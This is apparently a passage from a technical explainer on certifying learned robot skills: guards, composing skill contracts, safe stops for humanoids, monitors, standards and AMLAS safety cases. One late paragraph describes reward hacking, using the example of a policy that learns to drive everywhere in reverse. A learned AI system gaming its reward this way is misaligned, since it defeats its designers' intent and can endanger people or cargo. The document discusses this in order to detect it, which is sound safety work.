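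The models were better at detecting danger in advance. In the 24 settings examined for early warning, they gave some warning before up to 84 of 86 unsafe events. But at most 19 events, or 22%, had a useful warning, meaning one that left enough time to stop but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. Most of the other warnings came too early. A robot that stopped at each of them would be slow, and workers might start to ignore or disable the alarm.

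Wan and colleagues' analysis suggests that such detectors can safely remove commands from the permitted set, because a smaller set can't contain a new unsafe command. They must not add commands or cancel a check, even when they classify the scene as safe with high confidence. The same applies to the policy's own confidence score. If a high score lets a command skip the guard, an overconfident policy's unsafe commands can reach the motors unchecked.

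A threshold set by conformal prediction also needs new calibration when the policy changes, because a new policy may lead the robot into situations unlike those in the calibration data.

### Hazards that a guard cannot express

The guards above limit distance, speed or deviation from a path. Many hazards at the bench depend on the step of the task instead. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, designed a guard that takes this into account for a factory cell with a robot arm, a welder and an operator. In the original cell, a person who came too close triggered an emergency stop. Their guard chooses a response for each situation:

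| Situation | Response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot both use the workbench | The robot stops under monitoring | The operator leaves the bench |
| Operator reaches into the bench while the robot is elsewhere | The robot limits its force if it brings a part to the bench | The operator leaves the bench |
| Operator enters the safeguarded area during work | The welder switches off, and the robot monitors its distance | The operator leaves and confirms a notification |

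The method starts from a model of the cell that gives the probability of each event, including hazards that a faulty sensor fails to detect. A program searches for a guard that meets the safety rules and interferes as little as possible with the work, and a model checker verifies the result. The guard can respond only to situations that engineers have included in the model.

A guard of this kind could block the gripper from opening during the carry skill. But if it relied on the planner to report which skill was running, it would stop protecting the carry whenever the planner reported the handover too early. The guard needs its own evidence of the handover, such as a force-sensor reading that shows the pull required by the skill contract.

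Sharp edges are harder to guard against. To stop the arm from presenting a bracket with its edge first, the guard would have to recognise the bracket and work out how the gripper is holding it, and a vision system that can do this is probably learned too. The guard also can't correct some mistakes after they happen. Once the gripper has released a heavy part above someone's foot, no command to the arm will stop the part from falling.

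## Do safe skills stay safe when combined?

The bin-picking arm uses four skills in sequence (reach, grasp, carry and hand over), and each skill starts in the state where the previous one ended. A skill's contract guarantees safe behaviour only from the start states it lists. If the carry skill ends in a state that isn't on the handover skill's list, the worker can get hurt even though both skills satisfy their contracts.

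### The rule for sequences

A sequence is safe if every state in which one skill may end lies in the certified start set of the next. If R_i is the set of results of skill i and A_{i+1} is the set of states in which the next skill may start, the rule is:

R_i ⊆ A_{i+1}

If the first skill starts in A₁, its contract guarantees that the robot stays safe until the skill ends in R₁. Since R₁ lies inside A₂, the second skill's contract then applies, and so on to the end of the sequence. The argument doesn't depend on how a skill works, so the skills can be neural networks. The same rule applies when a skill fails. After a handover ends as "not taken", the arm still holds the part, and the planner may only run a skill that can start from there, such as one that returns the part to the bin.

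In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) described each controller as a funnel. The mouth is the set of states from which the controller works, and the spout is the set where it ends. Their robot batted a ball with a flat paddle, steered it past an obstacle and brought it to rest. No single controller could do all three, so they chained several, with each funnel's spout inside the mouth of the next. If a disturbance knocked the ball off course, the robot switched back to an earlier controller whose funnel mouth contained the ball's new state.

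In the bin-picking arm, one skill's funnel might end outside the range from which the next skill is safe. Suppose the grasp skill can leave the part rotated by up to 15 degrees in the gripper. The carry skill accepts up to 40 degrees and adds at most 2, so the part may reach the handover rotated by 17 degrees. The handover keeps the sharp edge away from the worker only up to 10 degrees. Grasping and carrying are both safe, but at 17 degrees the handover presents the edge to the worker's palm. The cause is the grasp, two skills earlier, so an engineer who examines only the handover may miss it.

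The handover contract drafted earlier has this gap. It forbids pointing a sharp edge at the worker, but its start conditions don't mention rotation, so read strictly, it requires the skill to handle any rotation, which the skill can't do. The engineer can add "rotated by at most 10 degrees" to the start conditions, but then the sequence breaks the rule. To fix the sequence, the engineer could retrain the grasp to be more precise, retrain the handover on rotated parts, or insert a short skill that measures the rotation and turns the wrist to correct it.

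### How small risks add up

Learned skills rarely keep their contracts every time. If skill i keeps its contract with probability p_i, the union bound gives a minimum for a sequence of n skills:

P(all n contracts hold) ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − p_i)

If ten skills each keep their contract with probability 0.99, the probability that all ten do is at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90. If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The union bound doesn't assume independence, and it is close to the exact figure here because two failures seldom occur in the same run. For the arm's four skills, the bound allows up to 4% of cycles to include a broken contract, or about 13 per shift of 320 handovers.

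The bound is valid only if each skill keeps its contract with probability 0.99 from the start states that the previous skill produces. A contract that guarantees 0.99 from every permitted start state meets this condition. An average measured on a test rig may not, because the rig may start the skill from easier states than the planner does. If one part in ten arrives rotated and the handover keeps its contract for only half of those, its overall probability of keeping the contract is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941. With nine other skills at 0.99, the bound for the sequence falls from 0.90 to 0.851.

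Testing each skill separately can also take more trials than testing the whole sequence. To show that four skills together fail in less than one cycle in 1,000, each skill has to fail less than once in 4,000, which takes four times as many trials per skill as testing the complete cycle. The extra work is worthwhile when the same skills appear in many different sequences.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

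Experiments suggest that mismatched start states are common. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes skills that reach their own goals but leave the robot, the objects or the camera view in a state the next skill can't work from. This problem differs from small errors building up during one skill, because the first skill ends correctly but in a state unlike anything in the next skill's training data.

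*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested this with the π0.5 policy, using ten simulated tabletop skills. The researchers formed 64 ordered pairs of skills that act on different objects and ran each pair ten times. When the second skill starts, the arm's pose, the camera's view and the arrangement of objects can all differ from training. The researchers replayed identical moments, changing these factors separately, and found that collisions with objects the first skill had moved mattered more than the changed view. The policy repeated its usual motion and hit whatever was now in the way.

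*Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by subtracting a skill's success rate in a sequence from its success rate alone. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate and then move a pudding. It got the mug onto the plate in all ten runs but completed the whole task in only one. In a failed run that the paper describes in detail, the robot couldn't find the pudding after placing the mug.

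A sequence can also have a low success rate simply because one of its skills is weak. The same robot learned to switch on a stove, succeeding in ten out of ten attempts, but never completed a longer task that also involved a pan. In the runs that Chen and colleagues inspected, it lost the pan after trying to grasp it, so the second skill was probably weak on its own. These were failures to complete a task, but a policy that follows its usual path regardless of what is there would also hit a worker's hand in that path.

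### From a task requirement to a requirement for each skill

The union bound gives a figure for the task based on figures for the skills. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) do the reverse in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They start from a requirement for the whole task, such as a success probability of at least 0.95, and calculate what each skill must achieve.

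Each of their skills has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The exit set of one skill must lie either completely inside or completely outside the entry set of another. The carry and handover skills above would not meet this condition, because only some of the carry's exit states are entry states for the handover.

The method then works as follows:

1. A high-level model groups together all situations in which the same skills may start. In this model, skill c leads to its exit state with probability p_c and to a single failure state otherwise.
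2. An optimisation program looks for the smallest total of the p_c values for which some route reaches the goal with the required probability. These values become the requirements for the skills.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement.
4. Test runs estimate how well the skill now performs, and the program recalculates the requirements.

For a simple chain of four skills with a target success probability of 0.95, the program would require each skill to succeed with a probability of about 0.987. Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its requirement from every entry state, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts.

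In their experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a labyrinth in which some rooms contained lava. Each move had a 10% chance of turning into a different one. The shortest route used four skills and went through the lava rooms. The program required a success probability of 0.97 from one lava-room skill, but that skill had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The program then switched to a route around the lava that used five other skills, and required 0.99 from each. Training continued until the estimated success probability of the whole route rose above 0.95.

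The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because they gave the separate skills their entry and exit conditions in advance.

The theorem requires the success probability from the worst entry state, but the experiment estimated the average success probability, using 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. Even 300 successes in a row would support a figure of 0.99 only for that average. The predictions still matched the measured success rates closely enough for choosing a route, but not for a safety claim.

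The model also doesn't distinguish nuisances, such as the worker at the bench not taking a part, from injuries, such as a cut. An integrator could count any run with an injury as a failure, so that the probability of injury is at most the probability of failure, but this would greatly overstate the risk if most failures are harmless. The rerouting would still be useful. If the handover can't meet its requirement with sharp brackets, the planner could have the robot put them on a tray for the worker to pick up.

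*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to skills whose only input is camera images. It also reuses trained skills in a new environment, where the method correctly predicted, before the agent had taken any steps there, that the combination would meet its target. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the framework to a wheeled robot. Engineers train the skills in a fast, simple simulation and then test them with the robot's other software in a more detailed one.

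The 2023 extension assumes that some mechanism detects when a skill has reached its exit state. With learned skills, this detection is often the weak point. In *Practice Makes Policies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a learned skill ends when the arm's joints have almost stopped moving or after 25 rounds of computation. An arm stuck against the rim of the bin would also meet the first condition. A vision-language model then compares the camera images with the goal, and the start of the next skill depends on the result.

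### Checking the hand-off

Chen and colleagues use a separate program to manage the transition between skills. When a skill ends, the program updates its estimate of the scene, tests whether the next skill's start conditions hold, and checks that nothing has undone earlier results. If a condition fails, the robot can look again, attempt a limited recovery or stop. After releasing an object, for example, the gripper must back away before the next grasp begins.

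On a real arm, this system succeeded in 66.7% of trials across three combined tasks, with ten trials per task. Its success rate ranged from 20% for putting two objects in the same basket to 100% for placing a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl. A system that kept its lessons in a text document instead of shared code succeeded in 26.7% of trials. The two systems differed in more than their hand-off checks, so the checks account for only part of the gain. Chen and colleagues describe the contracts as executable checks that don't guarantee correct behaviour in states the robot can't observe.

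*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* checks whether the space the next skill will need is clear. Each skill first runs alone while a program records which small cubes of space the arm passes through. Before starting a skill in a sequence, the robot returns its arm to a home position and tests whether anything now occupies those cubes. If the path is blocked, ordinary code clears it. With ten skills, engineers need ten recordings instead of tests of 90 ordered pairs. But the recordings show only where the arm has gone before, so they don't guarantee that a learned policy will keep it within the same space next time.

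*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one network generates both a skill's next movements and a number between 0 and 1 for each condition the planner uses, such as "the door is open". A value above 0.5 counts as true. The planner selects a skill, the robot runs it until the predicted conditions match the intended result, and the planner plans again.

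In a simulated test, the robot had to open a door and then align a block. When the researchers closed the door during the alignment, the predicted conditions changed and the planner reran the door-opening skill. In the best configuration for this environment, the network's predictions were 93.8% accurate, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor. On two more realistic simulated tasks, the separate predictor was better in some configurations.

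Quartey (2026) cautions in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that these predictions are not independent measurements of what happened, and that people still have to supply the list of conditions and the planning rules. Because the same network produces both the actions and the predictions, one error can affect both, which is a common-cause failure. If the network mistakes a rotated part for a straight one, it may present the sharp edge and report no problem. A separate sensor should therefore confirm any condition the safety argument relies on.

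Some methods change the robot's movement between skills instead of checking it. According to *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have trained short bridging policies, adjusted neighbouring skills to fit together, and moved the robot to a preferred starting position before the next skill. *DexStitch* (2026) labels the transition as a skill and runs it with the same policy as the others. A bridging skill needs a contract like any other and adds another term to the union bound.

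### Behaviour trees

Engineers often write the order of skills as a behaviour tree, a diagram whose end points are skills and checks. A control program goes through the tree many times a second, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. For the rotated part, a fallback node could first check whether the rotation is below 10 degrees and, if not, run the skill that turns the wrist.

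A behaviour tree makes the order of skills easy to read and lets engineers place start conditions directly before each skill. It doesn't establish which states a learned skill can end in, so engineers still have to check that each end state suits the next branch.

Many behaviour trees also retry a failed skill. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated three household tasks with random failures. A fixed sequence completed 67.7% of runs, and a behaviour tree that allowed three retries completed 92.7%. Their own system replanned after each step and completed every run, but their behaviour tree had no recovery branches, which real trees can include. They also assumed that each attempt fails independently. But a handover that fails because the part is rotated will probably fail again, and each retry exposes the worker to the risk again.

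### Skills that run at the same time

A robot may drive its base towards a worker while its arm extends the gripper. Suppose the driving skill keeps the base below 0.25 metres per second, and the handover skill keeps the gripper below 0.25 metres per second relative to the base. Both skills meet their contracts, but the gripper can approach the worker at almost 0.5 metres per second. For the same moving mass, a blow at 0.5 metres per second has four times the energy of one at 0.25.

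When skills run in parallel, each skill's assumptions must hold throughout the other's run, not just at the start. The handover skill might assume that the base stands still, and the driving skill might assume that the arm is folded. Each skill's guarantee may depend on the other's, but the argument still works if each skill relies only on what the other did up to the previous time step, because neither can then be the first to violate its guarantee.

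Parallel skills are also harder to test. If two skills have 100 distinguishable stages each, there are 10,000 combinations of stages, although most may never occur. The simplest solution for the bin-picking arm is to forbid overlap by starting the next reach only after the worker has taken the part.

### A permitted skill at the wrong time

The sequence rule determines which skills may follow one another, but the planner determines when each one starts. Suppose the worker is looking down, fitting the previous part to the frame. The gripper holds the next part securely, no hand is between the jaws, and the worker's face is far enough away. All the start conditions in the handover contract hold, so the planner may start the handover, and the arm moves a metal part towards someone who isn't expecting it. The engineer could require an open hand held out towards the gripper, but that adds another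 condition to check by camera. VASO's model checker can reject a plan with a forbidden order of skills, but it can't check whether the worker is ready.

A faulty check can also trigger the wrong action. In one case that Chen and colleagues report, the robot had correctly grasped and lifted a book. The program then looked for the book again and detected a similar one on the table. It recorded the lift as failed and opened the gripper. Opening the gripper is a reasonable response to an empty grasp, but with a heavy part above a worker's foot, it would cause the injury the check was meant to prevent. The response to a failed check should therefore be safe even if the check is wrong. Here the robot could have kept the gripper closed and measured the distance between its fingers.

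### Do central rules make safety compositional?

Qin and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this analysis. In their architecture, developers install skills as packages, and a central program called the runtime checks every requested action against the same rules and blocks any action that breaks one. They argue that safety is "compositional and system-wide" because the rules apply whichever package supplied the skill.

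For some rules this is correct, and the proof is short. If every single command respects a speed limit, so does every sequence of commands, however many skills produced them. Nobody has to compare end states with start states. The argument works when the runtime can decide from the current state and command alone, when its measurements are correct, and when blocking a command leaves the robot safe. Many hazards at the bench don't meet these conditions:

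| Rule | Do central checks enforce it for any combination of skills? |
|---|---|
| Only approved skills may use a tool | Yes, because the runtime knows which skill made the request |
| The gripper moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second | Yes, if the runtime measures the combined speed of arm and base |
| The arm never hits the worker | Only if the runtime allows for stopping distance, since blocking a command doesn't stop a moving arm at once |
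| The gripper stays closed until the worker pulls | Only if the runtime measures the pull and remembers it |
| No sharp edge points at the worker | Only if the runtime can recognise the part, its rotation and the worker's position |
| The gripper releases a trapped finger within a second | No, because blocking commands can't produce the movement that is needed |

Central rules about pulling and sharp edges need the same measurements as any other runtime guard. The AEROS runtime handles permissions and resources and leaves the meaning of the task to a separate supervisor in the same layer as the planner.

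The published test is also narrower than the claim. Qin and colleagues sent the runtime 18 types of request, 100 times each, including requests for a forbidden knife and for skills that didn't exist. The runtime made the right decision in all 1,800 cases, but they point out that fixed rules make this result certain in advance. The tests ran in simulation, and the rules applied when a skill was called, so a learned carry skill can pass such a check and then move dangerously.

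An integrator can still use central rules for limits on speed, force and access, and reserve the contracts for hazards that depend on the part, the worker or the order of steps. The central rules need a response other than blocking, because if the runtime blocks the arm's commands halfway through a handover, the worker may be holding one end of a sharp part while the gripper holds the other.

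## What is a safe stop in the middle of a skill?

Most machines have a simple safe state, in which the motors have no power and nothing moves. Maintaining this state takes no computer, sensor or electricity, so no later failure can end it. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. When the bin-picking arm is reaching for the bin with an empty gripper, cutting the power stops it regardless of the network's next command. But cutting the power is safe only if a motionless, unpowered robot can't hurt anyone, and that may not be true halfway through a skill.

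### When cutting the power causes harm

If the power fails while the arm is carrying a five-kilogram part one metre above a worker's foot, a gripper that needs a motor or a vacuum pump to hold the part will drop it. The part lands with about 49 joules, roughly twenty times the energy of a five-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second. A spring that keeps the jaws closed without power prevents this. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which the Machinery Regulation replaces, already requires that a power failure doesn't make a machine drop what it is holding. According to a summary of the changes by CEN, a European standards body, the new regulation extends the rule on power failures to a lost network connection, which matters for a robot whose planner runs on a remote server.

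A standstill can also prolong an injury. If the arm has pinned a worker's hand against the rim of the bin, cutting the power locks the brakes, and the hand stays trapped until someone releases the brakes. The arm should instead back away a few centimetres or let the worker push it aside.

Cutting power to a robot that balances on two legs is harmless only if the robot is already lying down or hanging from a support. If it loses power while walking, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

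### Exit states for each skill

An integrator can deal with these cases by giving each skill its own approved exit states, the conditions in which the skill may end when something interrupts it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. For the bin-picking arm, the list might look like this:

| Skill and moment of interruption | Approved exit state |
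|---|---|
| Reach, gripper empty | Arm at a standstill, power off |
| Grasp, jaws closing | Jaws open wider than a finger, arm at a standstill |
| Carry, part in the air | Jaws closed by a spring, arm at a standstill, nobody underneath |
| Hand over, worker not yet touching the part | Jaws closed, arm at a standstill |
| Hand over, worker and gripper both holding the part | Arm at a standstill, jaws closed until the worker pulls with five newtons for 0.2 seconds |

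A fallback controller must be able to reach the exit states without the learned policy, because the policy may have caused the stop. The skill contract should also list the exit states among the skill's results, since the planner needs a skill that can start from each of them.

Some exits, such as opening the jaws, need power, so they don't work in a power cut. The integrator can add a battery or change the skill. For example, if the carry skill never moves a part above the place where the worker stands, "nobody underneath" is always true and the arm can stop anywhere on its route. Changing the skill is probably better where the layout permits it.

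The right exit may also depend on the reason for the interruption. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a fault or hazard from withdrawn authorization, where the action may be safe but the robot no longer has permission. If a supervisor cancels an order during the carry, the arm could put the part on a tray, but it has to stop if a worker leans into its path. Industrial schemes for machine states, such as PackML and ISA-88, may already define some exits, but engineers should check that they cover every stage of the action.

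Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Suppose a ten-second handover is dangerous for 0.1 seconds, as the worker's fingers close on the part. A random interruption has a 1% chance of hitting that interval, so engineers would need about 300 interruptions for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They can avoid most of that work by also interrupting the skill at each change of contact.

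### The Siemens humanoid study

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how far the established methods apply to a robot that has to balance. Their robot, a small humanoid called the Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor partly enclosed the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain covered the open side.

When a person breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends a stop message over a wireless link with its own error checks. A program on the robot's computer receives the message and commands the balancing policy to keep the robot standing still. The robot may move again only after an operator resets the system. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot halts. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it for obstacles, but Ding and colleagues left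 the scanner out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

Ding and colleagues used the external equipment to locate the part of the emergency stop that engineers can't assess. Engineers can assess everything up to the outgoing stop message by the usual methods, so whatever they can't assess must lie on the robot. Where the Siemens reference emergency stop has two contactors of known reliability, the humanoid has a wireless receiver and a balancing policy, and neither has a PFHD (probability of dangerous failure per hour). They call this the fail-passive gap.

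The time from detection to standstill has six parts:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 |
| The safety controller evaluates it | 15 to 40 |
| The wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 |
| The robot's computer processes the message | 5 to 20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

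The slowest values add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues give as a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. The first four steps, which engineers can assess, take at most 0.1 seconds, so a faster light curtain would hardly shorten the total.

The worst case of 1.12 seconds is slightly optimistic because it uses the wireless link's normal delay. The watchdog allows a message to take up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. Both distances exceed the short side of the workspace, and the integrator still has to add allowances for the curtain's resolution and for the robot walking towards the person.

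Ding and colleagues also cut the communication in four ways: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the network cable behind it and stopped the safety controller. They tried each method three times, and every time the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. These twelve successes are encouraging, but if the trials were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the robot falls in fewer than about 22% of such stops. The team has yet to report results on unnecessary stops and on how stopping distance depends on walking speed.

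Ding and colleagues do not claim a performance level for the whole system. The G1's computer has no safety rating, so even the program that receives the stop message is uncertified. A safety-rated computer could fix that. The balancing policy is harder to fix because its errors, like those of a learned skill, are mostly systematic. It also has to keep working after the stop. A sensor failure or a push could topple the robot a minute later, whereas an arm with locked brakes would stay where it is. In the meantime, Ding and colleagues suggest restricting walking speed, limiting how often stops occur and using physical protection against falls.

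### Why a walking robot can't stop at once

A robot with both feet on the ground has a large area of support and can stop quickly. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

A simple model shows why. Treat the robot as a single mass at height h, moving forward at speed v. To come to rest, it has to press on the ground at least this far ahead of its centre of mass:

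v √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Roboticists call this place the capture point. With h at 0.7 metres and v at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 13 centimetres ahead. If the toes of the standing foot reach only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot can't stop on that foot and has to put the other foot down further forward. At 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is 8 centimetres ahead, so the robot can stop without another step.

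Stopping too hard can cause a fall. In the same model, the body tips over the toes if the robot decelerates faster than g × d/h, where d is how far the toes are ahead of the centre of mass. If d is 10 centimetres, the limit is 1.4 metres per second squared. Stronger brakes mostly make stops shorter and safer for an arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid has to stop as fast as it can without losing the ability to recover its balance. Engineers have to base the separation distance on the slowest case, a stop in mid-step.

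### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If some moments are bad for stopping, it helps to know which ones. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely from its current state x. They define the quantity it estimates as:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches its stopping posture within the time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way | the stop begins in x)

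A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The stoppable states are much like the recoverable region of the Simplex architecture, except that a network estimates the region from examples instead of an engineer calculating it.

Collecting the examples on a real robot would mean many falls, so Sun and colleagues recorded the robot's states as it took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another place and released it. They simulated a stop from each selected state and trained the network on the results. They then sampled new recordings more densely in the regions where the network had made mistakes. After 7,339 simulated stops, the network recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples.

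Most of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, not while it was walking. The stopping controller moved the arms back to a default posture without taking the surroundings into account, and they hit something on the way. An exit state for picking that first withdraws the hands from the cart might prevent many of these failures.

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold for a warning:

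| Threshold | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

The most cautious setting misses few dangerous states but gives a false alarm in 38% of the stoppable ones, which would constantly interrupt the work. On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states and 70.0% of the stoppable ones. The correct answers for these recordings also came from simulated stops, so the test doesn't show how often the real robot would have fallen or hit something. When the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation, the robot tripped over the edges of its feet more often, and the monitor recognised 74.7% of the unstoppable states, down from 88.8%.

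Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor satisfies the requirements of SIL 2 because it recognises more than 99% of unsafe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, conclude five months later that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable figure. The later view is more convincing. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, associates SIL 2 with at least 99% success only for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot made 40 picks an hour and each included one moment when it couldn't safely stop, a monitor that missed 0.6% of those moments would miss one about every four hours. Most misses would do no harm, because nobody would need the robot to stop at that moment, but the miss rate is still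 far above the SIL 2 limit. The 99% figure also comes only from simulated states in one task.

If a person steps in front of the robot while it is in an unstoppable state, even a correct warning leaves it two options: stop and risk a fall, or keep moving until a stop is safe. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery policy that first brings the robot back to a stoppable state. Recovery takes time, so engineers would have to increase the separation distance to allow for it. A better approach is to trigger the stop before the robot leaves the stoppable region, as a Simplex guard does.

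### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers industrial humanoid robots. According to a project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and ISO 13482 for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. It had reached committee draft stage by mid-2026. According to ISO, it will cover industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will address all significant hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse in workplaces where the public has no free access. It excludes household robots, fully remote-controlled robots, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A separate Part 2 will cover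 integration into a workplace, and the exit states of a particular task would probably belong there.

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, so publication is likely around mid-2028. It also says the drafting group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. Such a standard might require a balanced standstill without specifying how a manufacturer can show that a learned policy will achieve it. DIN lists a planned European version.

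China is moving faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, a robot that took 1.1 seconds to stop would travel at most about 55 centimetres. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the Chinese industry ministry began consulting in December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory standards, including standards that would cover mechanical and electrical safety.

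## How is a learned skill certified, and what happens after retraining?

Before the bin-picking arm goes into service, its integrator may have a certificate for the safety controller, a model checker's report on the planner and the results of several thousand test handovers. None of these shows by itself that the handover is safe. A safety case is the argument that connects them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

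The argument starts from one top claim and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, proof or certificate to support it. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions, evidence and the reasons for each split, so a claim without evidence is easy to spot.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. It has six stages, which run alongside development:

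| Stage | What engineers do | Example for the handover skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assign some of the system's safety requirements to the learned component | The skill must not release a part that nobody is holding |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The gripper stays closed until a pull of five newtons has lasted 0.2 seconds, with every approved glove |
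| 3. Data | Specify relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and collect separate sets for training, internal tests and verification | Demonstrations with left-handed and right-handed workers, filmed from the bench's own camera position |
| 4. Training | Train candidate models, record the design decisions and select a model by internal tests | A log of why the developers preferred one network to another |
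| 5. Verification | Check every requirement by test or proof, independently of the developers | Handovers to workers who were not in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitor it in use | Complete cycles at the bench, including a worker who lets go too early |

The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then tune the model to it. If a check fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

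AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If the risk assessment overlooked sharp edges, the arm can still cut someone even when all six stages succeed. Hawkins and colleagues wrote the method mainly for supervised learning, particularly for classifiers. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so AMLAS nominally covers the handover skill. But unlike a classifier's mistake, a policy's mistake moves the arm and so changes the next input the policy receives.

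### Extending AMLAS to trial and error

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed dataset to check. Stage 3 instead produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The requirements apply to sequences of actions, since a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

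Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones:

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
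| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed the targeted ones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3. The passes are also weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averages across missions. If one mission in ten spent 100 steps in unsafe zones and the others spent 6.6, the average would still be 15.9.

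The paper's formulas also contain mistakes that matter in a safety case. The properties for the model checker swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", and the printed reward formula adds points for a collision. The results suggest that the software was correct, but someone independent still has to compare each formula with the requirement it should express.

Reward hacking, where a policy scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, needs particular attention. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. They want the log of erroneous behaviour to include whole sequences, because no single reversing command would look wrong.

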